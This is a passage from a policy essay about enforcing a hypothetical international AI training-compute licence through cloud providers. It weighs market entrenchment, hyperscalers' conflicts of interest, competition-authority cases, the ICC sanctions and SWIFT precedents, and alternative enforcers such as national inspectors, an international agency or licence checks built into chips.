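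The two statements are compatible, but the reason given for the first is weaker than it looks. A narrow rule protects small web-hosting firms, which would never host a training run anyway, but not firms trying to enter the market for such runs, where concentration matters. The developer's $14.4 million order is already near the bottom of the range that Heim and colleagues had in mind, and a lower threshold would cover many more providers.

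Nobody has measured how a compliance duty like this one changes a cloud market. The closest evidence concerns the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest. The overall change had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

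This supports the premise about customers' preferences better than the one about fixed costs. The websites chose which suppliers to drop, perhaps because a few well-known names seemed legally safer. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found a larger effect on the firms that had to comply. They studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones.

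Both studies concern businesses that are cheap to start, whereas a data centre can cost billions. The CMA found that capital costs and economies of scale already keep competitors out of cloud infrastructure, so a $2 million programme would make challenging Amazon only slightly harder. It could matter much more to a provider with 500 chips. Entrenchment therefore seems a real risk if the threshold is low, but probably a slight one if only the very largest runs need a licence.

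### Checking a competitor

The first premise of the misuse argument is true of the three largest hyperscalers. They build their own models and have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers that also rent chips from them.

| Company | Own models | Investments in other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini | About 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 |
| Microsoft | MAI | About 27% of OpenAI in October 2025; up to $5 billion promised to Anthropic in November 2025 |
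| Amazon | Nova | $8 billion committed to Anthropic by the end of 2024; up to $50 billion promised to OpenAI in February 2026 |

These investments give the hyperscalers mixed motives. If Microsoft wrongly refused Anthropic, it would damage a company it had agreed to invest in. No hyperscaler owns shares in the developer in A, so the provider would lose only the developer's order by delaying.

Enforcement would also give providers new information. A provider already knows how many chips its own customers rent and for how long. A licence scheme would add the names of their investors and the size of the run the licence allows. An appeal might also reveal the developer's measured utilisation, a good guide to how efficiently its engineers train models. If providers shared information about large customers, as some proposals recommend, a hyperscaler would learn about competing developers that rent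 from other providers. From the size and start date of a run, it could estimate how capable a competitor's next model would be and when it might appear.

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others couldn't get. The European Commission raised a similar concern about online shopping in 2020, when it accused Amazon of using non-public data about independent sellers on its marketplace to guide its own retail business. Amazon promised in 2022 not to use such data, and the Commission closed the case without finding that Amazon had broken the law.

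The effect on refusals is easier to see with the earlier formula. Let r be what the provider's own AI business would gain from the developer's delay. The provider refuses when:

p × L + r > m

If the developer has passed the check, p is about 0.1%, so with L at $250 million the expected penalty is $250,000. The order is worth $5 million in profit, so the provider would refuse it if r were more than $4.75 million. That is less than 0.05% of the annual profit of an AI business that makes a $10 billion profit each year.

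However, a hyperscaler could make the same calculation today, since it is already free to choose its customers. In practice, the hyperscalers rent to their competitors. Google rents chips to Anthropic, whose models compete with Gemini, and Amazon signed a $38 billion contract with OpenAI in November 2025. A provider gains little by turning away an order if the customer can book the same chips elsewhere, so r is usually small.

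A licence scheme could change this if one provider's refusal led others to refuse. If the provider reported that the developer's investor looked suspicious, and every other provider saw the report, the developer might get no chips anywhere, and r would be much larger. The provider would also run little risk of being caught, because a malicious refusal would look like a cautious one.

AI companies sometimes refuse customers for competitive reasons. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the coding tool Windsurf's direct access to its models with a few days' notice. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and one of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling its models to OpenAI. That case involved models rather than chips, and Anthropic was open about its motive. A company that enforces licence rules could give a regulatory reason instead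 of the competitive one.

There seems to be no documented case of a hyperscaler refusing chips to an AI developer to hold it back. The risk of misuse depends mostly on how the scheme handles information, which treaty drafters can control.

### When a company checks itself

Google trains Gemini in its own data centres. A rule that applied only when a provider served an outside customer would not cover that training. Heim and colleagues want to close this gap so that an AI company can't avoid the rules by classifying its computing as internal or by failing to name itself as a customer.

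A company's compliance officers would then be judging an order from their own colleagues. They might assume 40% utilisation for the developer in A but accept the in-house team's own figure of 34%. If they were too lenient, there would be no refused customer to complain, so the case would never reach a dispute procedure.

The company would also have far more at stake than the profit on an order. Let V be the value to it of a model that it has no licence to train, and d the chance that the licensing authority finds out. Considering money alone, the company has a reason to obey only if:

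d × L > V

If the model is worth $1 billion, a $250 million penalty wouldn't deter the company even if it were certain to be caught. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the penalty has to exceed $5 billion. Fines aren't the only deterrent. Some of the thousands of people who work on a frontier model would probably report an illegal run, and executives could go to prison if the law made it a crime. But these are reasons to expect outsiders to find out, and they would be less likely to do so under a scheme that relied on the company's own report.

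### What competition authorities have done

The UK inquiry recommended in July 2025 that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let it impose rules of conduct on each company. On 31 March 2026 the CMA's board declined to open investigations into that status for now, a decision that Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* calls a surprise. According to Tech Policy Press, the CMA accepted non-binding commitments from the two companies on egress fees and on making their services work with competitors' services. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* describes the rapid development of AI and the companies' own recent steps as part of the background.

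The CMA instead investigated Microsoft's business software, and on 16 October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in that market. It must decide by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem*, 2026). It also reported in October that Amazon and Microsoft could do more to improve choice in the cloud, and in November it asked for further technical evidence (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026).

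Separately, the CMA decided in 2024 that it had no power to investigate Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic as mergers, and it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in March 2025. It found that Google and Microsoft had not gained enough influence or control for merger law to apply. In Amazon's case, Anthropic's UK turnover and the two companies' combined share of supply were too small. These decisions do not show that a cloud company would treat its partner's competitors impartially.

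The EU's Digital Markets Act puts special duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that form an important gateway between businesses and their customers. In June 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services qualify as gatekeepers, even though they don't meet the Act's usual numerical thresholds (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). It cited the services' size, their investment and the cost to customers of leaving them.

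The Commission also found that the two companies' AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor" in customers' choice of cloud. The CMA had concluded a year earlier that AI played only a limited role in that choice. The market may have changed, or the two authorities may have weighed different evidence.

*EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission had a draft decision by October and planned to designate both services in November. In early December, Reuters' unnamed sources still expected the designation, but the Commission hadn't confirmed it, according to *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026). After designation, the companies would have six months to comply and could be fined up to 10% of their global sales, or 20% for repeated breaches. Amazon has objected that the EU already regulates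 cloud services under another law and that more rules could discourage investment.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened a broad investigation of Microsoft in late 2024, and the company confirmed to ProPublica that it had received a demand for information. The new administration continued the inquiry, and Fortune (2025) reported that most of the questions concerned software licensing, particularly as it relates to cloud computing. By February 2026 the FTC had sent demands to at least six of Microsoft's competitors and was also asking about Microsoft's AI products, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026).

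These inquiries provide good evidence that the largest cloud companies have market power. None of them is about a provider that refuses to supply computing power on a government's orders, so their remedies would help the developer only indirectly.

### Why a small number of providers helps

The market concentration that worries competition authorities also makes cloud enforcement feasible. Interconnected compared more than 4,000 American banks with the handful of cloud companies that matter for AI. A licensing authority could thoroughly inspect ten providers every year, but not 500. Having hundreds of providers would also make it easier for a dishonest developer to split a run into pieces below the threshold.

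This is a good argument for having few providers that can host the largest runs, but not for having as few as possible. If three companies control nearly all the chips, two mistaken refusals could shut the developer out almost completely, and the authority would depend on those companies too much to punish them severely. With 10 or 15 providers, inspectors could still visit all of them and the developer could go elsewhere. The high cost of data centres will probably keep the number low anyway, so the treaty doesn't need to reduce it further.

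The conflict of interest also depends on the provider. CoreWeave rents out chips but doesn't compete to build frontier models, so it has less reason than Google to hinder the developer. But such firms are not fully independent. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and a provider might hesitate to upset such an important customer.

### Remedies

One remedy for misuse is to put the people who check customers in a compliance unit separate from the rest of the company. The unit would keep its records on its own systems and log everyone who opened a file. Its staff's pay wouldn't depend on the success of the company's AI models, and the company would need the authority's consent to dismiss the head of the unit.

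Such barriers can fail. In 2003 ten large investment firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle American regulators' charges, which included allowing their banking business to influence their supposedly independent research on companies. The settlement required stricter separation between research and banking. A separate unit would make it harder for AI teams to see competitors' plans, but it would still belong to the same shareholders and refuse too often in order to protect the company from penalties.

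A non-discrimination duty would require the provider to treat a competitor's order as it treats its own. Designating Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) would limit how far they could favour their own products, and would require interoperability and data portability, according to Foo in *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech "gatekeeper" rules*. But the DMA's main rule against self-preferencing is about how a platform ranks products and would be hard to apply to a refusal to rent chips, so the DMA may not supply such a duty. A more useful rule forbids a gatekeeper to compete with its business customers using non-public data that they provide or generate when they use its service. The European Commission is investigating whether the DMA's duties deal effectively with unfair practices in the cloud.

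A treaty could state the duty more precisely by requiring the provider to use the same utilisation figure, identity checks and deadlines for every customer, including its own AI teams. A developer could then prove discrimination by showing that the provider had applied a different figure to it, without proving a motive. The duty has to cover in-house orders because a rule limited to outside customers would let a provider treat them all equally harshly.

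Someone outside a cloud company needs to check the computing it does for its own AI division. The division would hold a licence like any other developer, and the company's data centres would report chip-hours to the authority's register. Inspectors employed by the authority would compare those reports with evidence that the company doesn't produce, such as the electricity supplier's meter readings. A cluster of 60,000 H100s draws roughly 80 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Electricity use doesn't show whether the chips are training a model or serving users, so inspectors would also need access to the site and to records of the jobs. Outside inspection is the most important of the remedies, because nothing else would catch a company that approved its own unlicensed run.

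A shared screening service could reduce both entrenchment and misuse. One independent body would check the identity, ownership and licence of every large customer, and tell the provider only whether it could serve the order. SWIFT, the bank messaging network, has run a similar registry since 2014. Banks file their ownership and compliance documents there once for many correspondent banks to consult, although each bank still makes its own decision. A cloud provider using such a service wouldn't learn who had invested in a competitor. The licensing authority could run the service itself as part of answering providers' queries.

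The service would cost small providers much less than running their own programmes. If it cost $20 million a year and covered 2 million rented chips, a fee of $10 per chip would pay for it. The provider with 500 chips would pay $5,000 instead of $2 million. The provider with 500,000 chips would pay $5 million, more than its own programme would have cost, so the hyperscalers might resist a per-chip fee.

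The main drawback is that a mistake by the shared service would bar the developer from every provider at once, whereas separate checks might not all be wrong. The service would therefore need a quick way to correct its records and should send each correction to every provider that received the wrong answer.

The authority could also license the providers and require separation, equal treatment and inspection as conditions of the licence. This would help prevent misuse but could further entrench existing providers, since a slow or expensive application would keep new ones out. The treaty should set published criteria, a deadline for decisions and lighter requirements for providers that can host only small runs, and it shouldn't limit the number of licences.

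The threat of withdrawing a provider's licence would be credible against a firm with 500 chips but much less so against Amazon, because thousands of customers that had done nothing wrong could also lose their computing power. For the largest companies, the authority would need penalties it could realistically impose, such as fines scaled to revenue or a ban on the company's own training runs until it had corrected the violation.

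## Whether the arrangement can be legitimate

Separate compliance units and outside inspectors would make a cloud provider fairer, but the developer in A could still ask why it should obey a refusal it believes is wrong. It might be able to rent chips in a country outside the treaty. If the scheme has a moral right to rule, the developer has a reason to appeal instead. Whether people accept the scheme is a separate question, which a survey could answer. Voters in the treaty states might be content with a scheme that shut out every developer from poor countries, and might resent a fair one because it made AI services more expensive.

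Legitimacy also differs from legality and due process. The provider's refusal is legal if B's law requires it, even if B is a dictatorship. A company can also give its customers reasons, a hearing and an appeal while enforcing rules it had no right to make. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that Meta's Oversight Board can make decisions about posts fairer but can't explain why Meta should have so much power over public debate.

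Abiri is mainly concerned with public acceptance and argues that good performance doesn't guarantee it. Social media let far more people publish and organise, yet users still questioned why a few firms set the rules. Part of the evidence comes from psychologist Tom Tyler's 1984 interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents, whose views of the police and courts depended more on whether they felt fairly treated than on whether they got the result they wanted. But a developer with lawyers and a $14.4 million order may care more about the result.

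### The main tests

In 2006, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard of legitimacy for international institutions. An institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states. It should also respect basic human rights, do more good than the feasible alternatives, and follow the procedures it claims to follow. Outsiders need enough information to check all this. Buchanan and Keohane don't treat every item as strictly necessary, but an institution that meets more of them has a better claim to be obeyed.

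Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist who studied the European Union, distinguished "input" legitimacy, which comes from people's participation in decisions, from "output" legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. An AI licence created by treaty would probably rely heavily on output legitimacy, because few citizens would take part in setting a computation threshold.

The legal scholars Benedict Kingsbury, Nico Krisch and Richard Stewart focus mainly on fair procedure. In 2005 they described an emerging "global administrative law", under which international regulators should be transparent, allow participation, give reasons for their decisions, act lawfully and be subject to effective review. They apply it to national officials carrying out treaties and to private bodies as well as to international organisations, so it would cover every part of a licence scheme. They don't claim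 that it makes a regulator democratic.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses three conditions for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Someone must be able to see what the decision-maker does, require it to justify itself, and impose consequences. Under most of the proposals for cloud enforcement, the provider's regulator could do all three, but the developer could do none of them.

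The case for the arrangement can be put as an argument:

1. States consent to the treaty.
2. The treaty names cloud companies as enforcers.
3. Their enforcement prevents grave harm.
4. Therefore cloud companies may legitimately refuse unlicensed developers.

### Whose consent?

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't agreed to it. This protects the governments of non-party states better than it protects their developers. Suppose country N stays outside the AI treaty, and a developer there orders 4,000 H100s from the provider in B. B can forbid the sale without N's consent, because a state may control trade from its own territory.

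The moral position depends on whether the developer can rent advanced chips elsewhere. If they are easy to rent outside the treaty, B has only declined to help. But if the treaty states control nearly all of them, those states decide whether anyone in N can train a large model, and nobody in N had a say in the rules.

Nuclear trade has raised the same problem, because access for countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty has depended partly on the backing of a powerful state. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states set up after India's 1974 nuclear test, restricted exports to countries that hadn't accepted full international inspection. In 2008 the group exempted India, which had never joined the treaty, after American lobbying. Pakistan, also outside the treaty, got no such exemption.

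An AI treaty could let developers from non-party states apply for licences on the same terms as everyone else, with the same right of appeal. They would still have no vote on the rules, but they could get cloud access by meeting them. The draft by Scher and colleagues would instead restrict cloud access by country, so even a careful developer in a non-party state couldn't qualify.

Members' consent may also be weak. A poor country might join only because the other members would otherwise withhold chips. The Vienna Convention voids a treaty obtained by the threat of force but not one obtained by economic pressure, although some states tried to have it included in 1969. The rules may also change after a state joins. If the threshold fell from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ operations, the treaty would cover companies that nobody had in mind when their governments signed. The consent premise is therefore strongest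 for democratic members that can vote on each change, and weakest for developers in countries with no realistic choice but to join.

### Can a treaty authorise a company?

States have let classification societies apply ship-safety treaties for decades, so giving private firms such work has precedent. Abiri wants private power to have "public authorship", meaning that institutions people recognise as speaking for them write the rules. A treaty's licence requirement, if ratified by parliaments, would do much to provide the public authorship that Meta's Oversight Board lacks.

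However, treaties usually leave the means of enforcement to each state. The AI treaty might say only that members must prevent unlicensed training, and B might then give the job to cloud companies by statute. A would have agreed to the ban without agreeing to who enforces it, and the developer in A would be subject to a company that only B had chosen. The treaty itself should therefore name the companies' tasks.

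It would also authorise only the decisions it specifies, so it would support a refusal based on the register much more strongly than one based on the provider's own judgment.

### Can good results excuse weak procedure?

The harm premise is strongest if an unlicensed run could cause a catastrophe, because few people would want a provider to keep such a run going during a legal dispute. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the US Supreme Court let city officials seize and destroy food they considered rotten without first holding a hearing. The Court's reasoning depended on the owner being able to sue afterwards and win damages if the food had been fit to eat.

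This supports acting before a hearing, but not doing without one altogether. A supporter of the scheme might reply that even a later hearing is dangerous, because the reviewers will sometimes be wrong. Suppose an authority withdraws 100 licences and 20 of the withdrawals are mistakes. A review restores 18 of those 20 licences, but also restores one that should have stayed withdrawn. If each wrongly excluded developer would otherwise have lost $40 million, the review saves:

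18 × $40 million = $720 million

The review is worth having if the one bad restoration does less expected harm than that. If the restoration does $10 billion of harm, the review makes things worse.

Even a danger that serious is no reason for the authority to leave a false report on file or make the developer bear the loss. The authority could correct its records and pay compensation without letting anyone train a model.

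It would also be hard to prove the scheme was preventing catastrophes. If none happened, supporters would credit the treaty, while critics would say the danger had never been real. An authority that justified itself by results would need to publish results people could check, such as how many unlicensed runs it had stopped and how often reviewers had found it wrong. Good results can excuse haste and some secrecy, but they are a poor substitute for review, because outsiders would need review to learn whether the results were good.

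### The prosecutor's email account

Legitimate enforcement also has to be neutral, which means a provider applies the treaty's rules the same way whoever the customer is and whichever government objects. The best-known test of a cloud company's neutrality involves the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. More than 100 states have joined the treaty that created the court, but the United States, where the court's main software supplier is based, has not.

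In February 2025 President Trump sanctioned the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after its judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. Under the order, anyone who gave Khan "financial, material, or technological support" risked fines and prison. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his email. Court staff told the agency that Microsoft had cancelled his address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*). Microsoft didn't respond to the agency's request for comment.

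Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later said that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. But heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that a spokesperson also referred to a "process that led to excluding the sanctioned official from Microsoft services", during which the company had been in contact with the court. Smith's denial doesn't contradict the claim that Khan was cut off, because Smith was talking about the court and the spokesperson about one person.

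It remains unclear whether Microsoft disconnected Khan on its own or the court did it after Microsoft raised the problem. Microsoft declined to explain what it meant by "disconnection" and didn't clarify whether it affected only a private account. The court wouldn't comment (Techzine's *Dutch parliament highly critical of Microsoft’s ICC blockade*). There is no public evidence that an American official asked for the disconnection.

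The German magazine *WirtschaftsWoche* reported that Microsoft's lawyers had since settled on a different view. On this view, Microsoft only supplies a platform and the customer decides which employees may use it, so the company would not intervene in a similar case. That might protect the court's staff, but it wouldn't help an AI developer, because the developer would itself be the customer.

The court depended on American technology for much more than email. Thorne reports in *Artificial Sanctions* that it had a $1.2 million contract for Microsoft's Azure cloud, and that staff said shortly before the sanctions that they stored essentially all their evidence in the cloud. A licensing authority would be similarly vulnerable if it kept its register and case files with one of the hyperscalers it supervised, because that company's home government could threaten the authority's work.

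On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the whole International Criminal Court. American companies have six months to end their business with it, and eight allied governments, including Japan and the United Kingdom, objected (Quell (2026), *‘Piece by piece’*). But on the same day OFAC (2026), the US Treasury's sanctions office, issued a general licence for certain transactions involving telecommunications and business software. *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), by the Russian state agency Sputnik, cites a report in the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* that the licence lets American technology companies keep supplying such software and has no end date.

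By then the court had replaced Microsoft's software with the German package openDesk and paid staff months in advance (Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*). The exemption suggests that even a government trying to dismantle an institution may let that institution's software suppliers keep serving it. But the US can revoke such a licence, so the court's access to American software depends on the government that wants to close the court.

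None of this shows that Microsoft was hostile to the court. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, written before the October sanctions, found that American technology companies were still working with it. The episode shows that a company may be unable to stay neutral when its home state threatens its staff with prison.

### SWIFT and the Iranian banks

SWIFT, the bank messaging network based in Belgium, has cut off Iranian banks twice. In 2012 it disconnected banks that the EU had sanctioned, because EU law required it to. It reconnected most of them in 2016, after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme. The United States abandoned that agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, while the EU continued to support it. That November SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks again. It called the step "regrettable" but necessary for the financial system's "stability and integrity",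 as Christakis recounts.

The second suspension is more troubling for treaty enforcement, because SWIFT's home governments opposed the policy behind it. Earlier that year the EU had extended its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions, to cover the restored American measures on Iran. But SWIFT's members included banks that needed access to dollars. The EU expressed regret about the suspension.

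A later case shows how limited the blocking statute's protection is. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland, whose parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States, ended its phone and internet contracts with the German branch of Iran's Bank Melli. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that a company may end such a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying American sanctions, it must prove that it wasn't. Judges must also consider whether forcing the company to continue would cause it disproportionate losses.

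The EU has considered using the statute to protect the ICC. Quell reported in October that the Dutch foreign minister had called it the "nuclear option". Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urged the European Commission in November to activate the statute promptly.

### When the home state disagrees with the treaty

A hyperscaler's home state could order it to refuse a developer that holds a valid treaty licence, which would wrong only that customer. The state could also order it to serve a developer that has no licence, such as a military laboratory, and this could defeat the treaty.

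In either case the provider would probably obey its home state. An American company that breaks sanctions law risks a criminal fine of $1 million, and its managers risk 20 years in prison. A provider that broke the treaty would normally be punished under national law, which its home state, having given the conflicting order, would control. Trade treaties let members depart from the rules to protect "essential security interests", and an AI treaty would almost certainly contain a similar exception. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel held that it could review a state's use of the trade exception, but the United States has consistently rejected such review.

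Host states have some influence too. The developer's chips are in C, so C could require the provider's local subsidiary to honour any valid treaty licence. The subsidiary's staff would then face penalties in C for obeying B. This works best if C can keep the data centre running without B's help, which is roughly what the largest cloud companies have been promising Europe.

### Promises to European customers

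In April 2025 Microsoft promised to uphold Europe's digital resilience "regardless of geopolitical and trade volatility". It said it would add a binding clause to its contracts with European governments and the European Commission, under which it could go to court if another government ordered it to suspend their cloud services.

A promise to go to court is weaker than a promise to keep serving the customer, because a company normally has to obey an order until a judge suspends it. American judges sometimes intervene. In May 2025 Eric Iverson, an American lawyer in the ICC prosecutor's office, won temporary protection from prosecution under the sanctions order. The ruling covered only Iverson, so other American staff would have had to sue separately. The clause in Microsoft's contracts is for public bodies, so a private AI developer wouldn't benefit from it.

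Technical separation gives customers more protection than a lawsuit. Amazon has designed its European Sovereign Cloud to be run by EU residents and to keep working if it loses its connection to the rest of the world. Google offers "air-gapped" systems, which have no outside connection. Under an agreement with Microsoft, SAP would keep Microsoft's services running for government clients of SAP's Delos Cloud in an emergency, including one caused by sanctions, according to Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025).

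Christakis points out that such systems still depend on outsiders for software updates, security certificates and spare parts. This dependence is a serious weakness for a hospital or a ministry, which needs its systems for years. It matters less to the developer in A, whose 60-day run could probably finish on a disconnected cluster.

These promises have not yet been seriously tested. No government is publicly known to have ordered a hyperscaler to shut down a European government's cloud, and the October 2026 software exemption spared companies from having to choose whether to keep serving the ICC. The danger comes from the EU as well as the United States, since EU sanctions led to Nayara Energy's loss of service in India.

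Independence from the home state would also make a treaty harder to enforce in one respect. A data centre that can keep running despite an order from Washington can also do so despite one from the licensing authority. The treaty would then depend on the host state to stop an unlicensed run, and would need a way to deal with an unwilling host.

### Who else could enforce a licence?

National inspectors would be public officials, answerable to a legislature and the courts. Rost rated six existing arrangements for governing AI and gave the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of AI medical devices the top grade for accountability. The agency publishes summaries of its decisions and a database of harmful incidents, and can withdraw a product. These are one researcher's ratings, but they suggest that a national regulator can meet the accountability test if it has enough expertise and legal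 power.

Its weakness is that B's inspectors work for B and so may not be neutral. They might be strict with a foreign developer and lenient with a national champion. European authorities had approved Volkswagen's diesel cars for years before American regulators exposed the company's cheating on emissions tests in 2015. That is a reason to want inspectors from more than one country, though it doesn't prove favouritism.

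An international agency could send mixed teams, though its neutrality would depend on who employed them. The UN commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s borrowed most of its staff from governments. In 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the commission to spy on Iraq, and that December the Security Council replaced it with a body whose inspectors were UN employees. States can also influence which inspectors an agency uses. In 2023 Iran barred several of the International Atomic Energy Agency's most experienced inspectors, as its agreement with the agency allowed.

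Such an agency would take time to build. States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and its inspectors began work in mid-1997. International inspectors also mostly observe and report. The International Atomic Energy Agency can't switch off a reactor, and an AI agency would probably still need a data centre operator to stop a run.

Licence checks built into chips could remove that need. In one design, a chip performs a fixed amount of work and then stops until it receives a new permission, signed with a secret digital key. This would avoid the risk that a cloud company refuses too many customers for fear of penalties or favours its own AI business. But the chip would enforce a mistaken licence withdrawal immediately, and the customer would get no explanation from it. The technology also isn't ready, and most chips already in use weren't built for it.

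Whoever held the key would have more power than any cloud company. If a single American firm held it, the United States could order that firm to withhold permission from developers anywhere in the world. The treaty could divide the key among five states and require signatures from any three. No single state could then approve or block a developer, but any three together could do either.

| Test | Cloud provider | National inspectors | International agency | Checks in chips |
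|---|---|---|---|---|
| State consent | B may choose the enforcer alone | B chooses the enforcer | Members create it together | Members must agree who holds the keys |
| Participation | Little, unless the treaty requires it | Through B's politics, where A's developer has no vote | Member states vote, and developers could comment | Only while states write the rules |
| Fair procedure | Needs a new appeal body | B's courts can review decisions | Needs its own tribunal, because of immunity | Needs a human appeal and a quick way to restore permission |
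| Results | Can stop a run now, but weak on its own company's runs | Can inspect in-house runs, but needs skilled staff | Could compare countries, but takes years to build | Hard to avoid by changing provider, but not ready |
| Accountability | To its regulator and shareholders | To B's legislature and courts | To member states | To the key holders |
| Neutrality | Likely to follow its home state | Likely to follow B | Good if it controls its own staff and money | Good if no state controls the keys |

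On these tests, cloud companies have the weakest claim to decide who may train a model but the best practical means of stopping a run. An international agency with its own staff has the best claim to decide, at least if its members include the countries whose developers it regulates. In Rost's six cases, legitimacy and people's ability to contest decisions came under strain more consistently than the ability to correct an AI system. A treaty could easily repeat this pattern by setting up the means to shut down runs before the means to appeal. Under the treaty, the companies' duty to refuse should take effect only once the appeal body is ready to hear cases.
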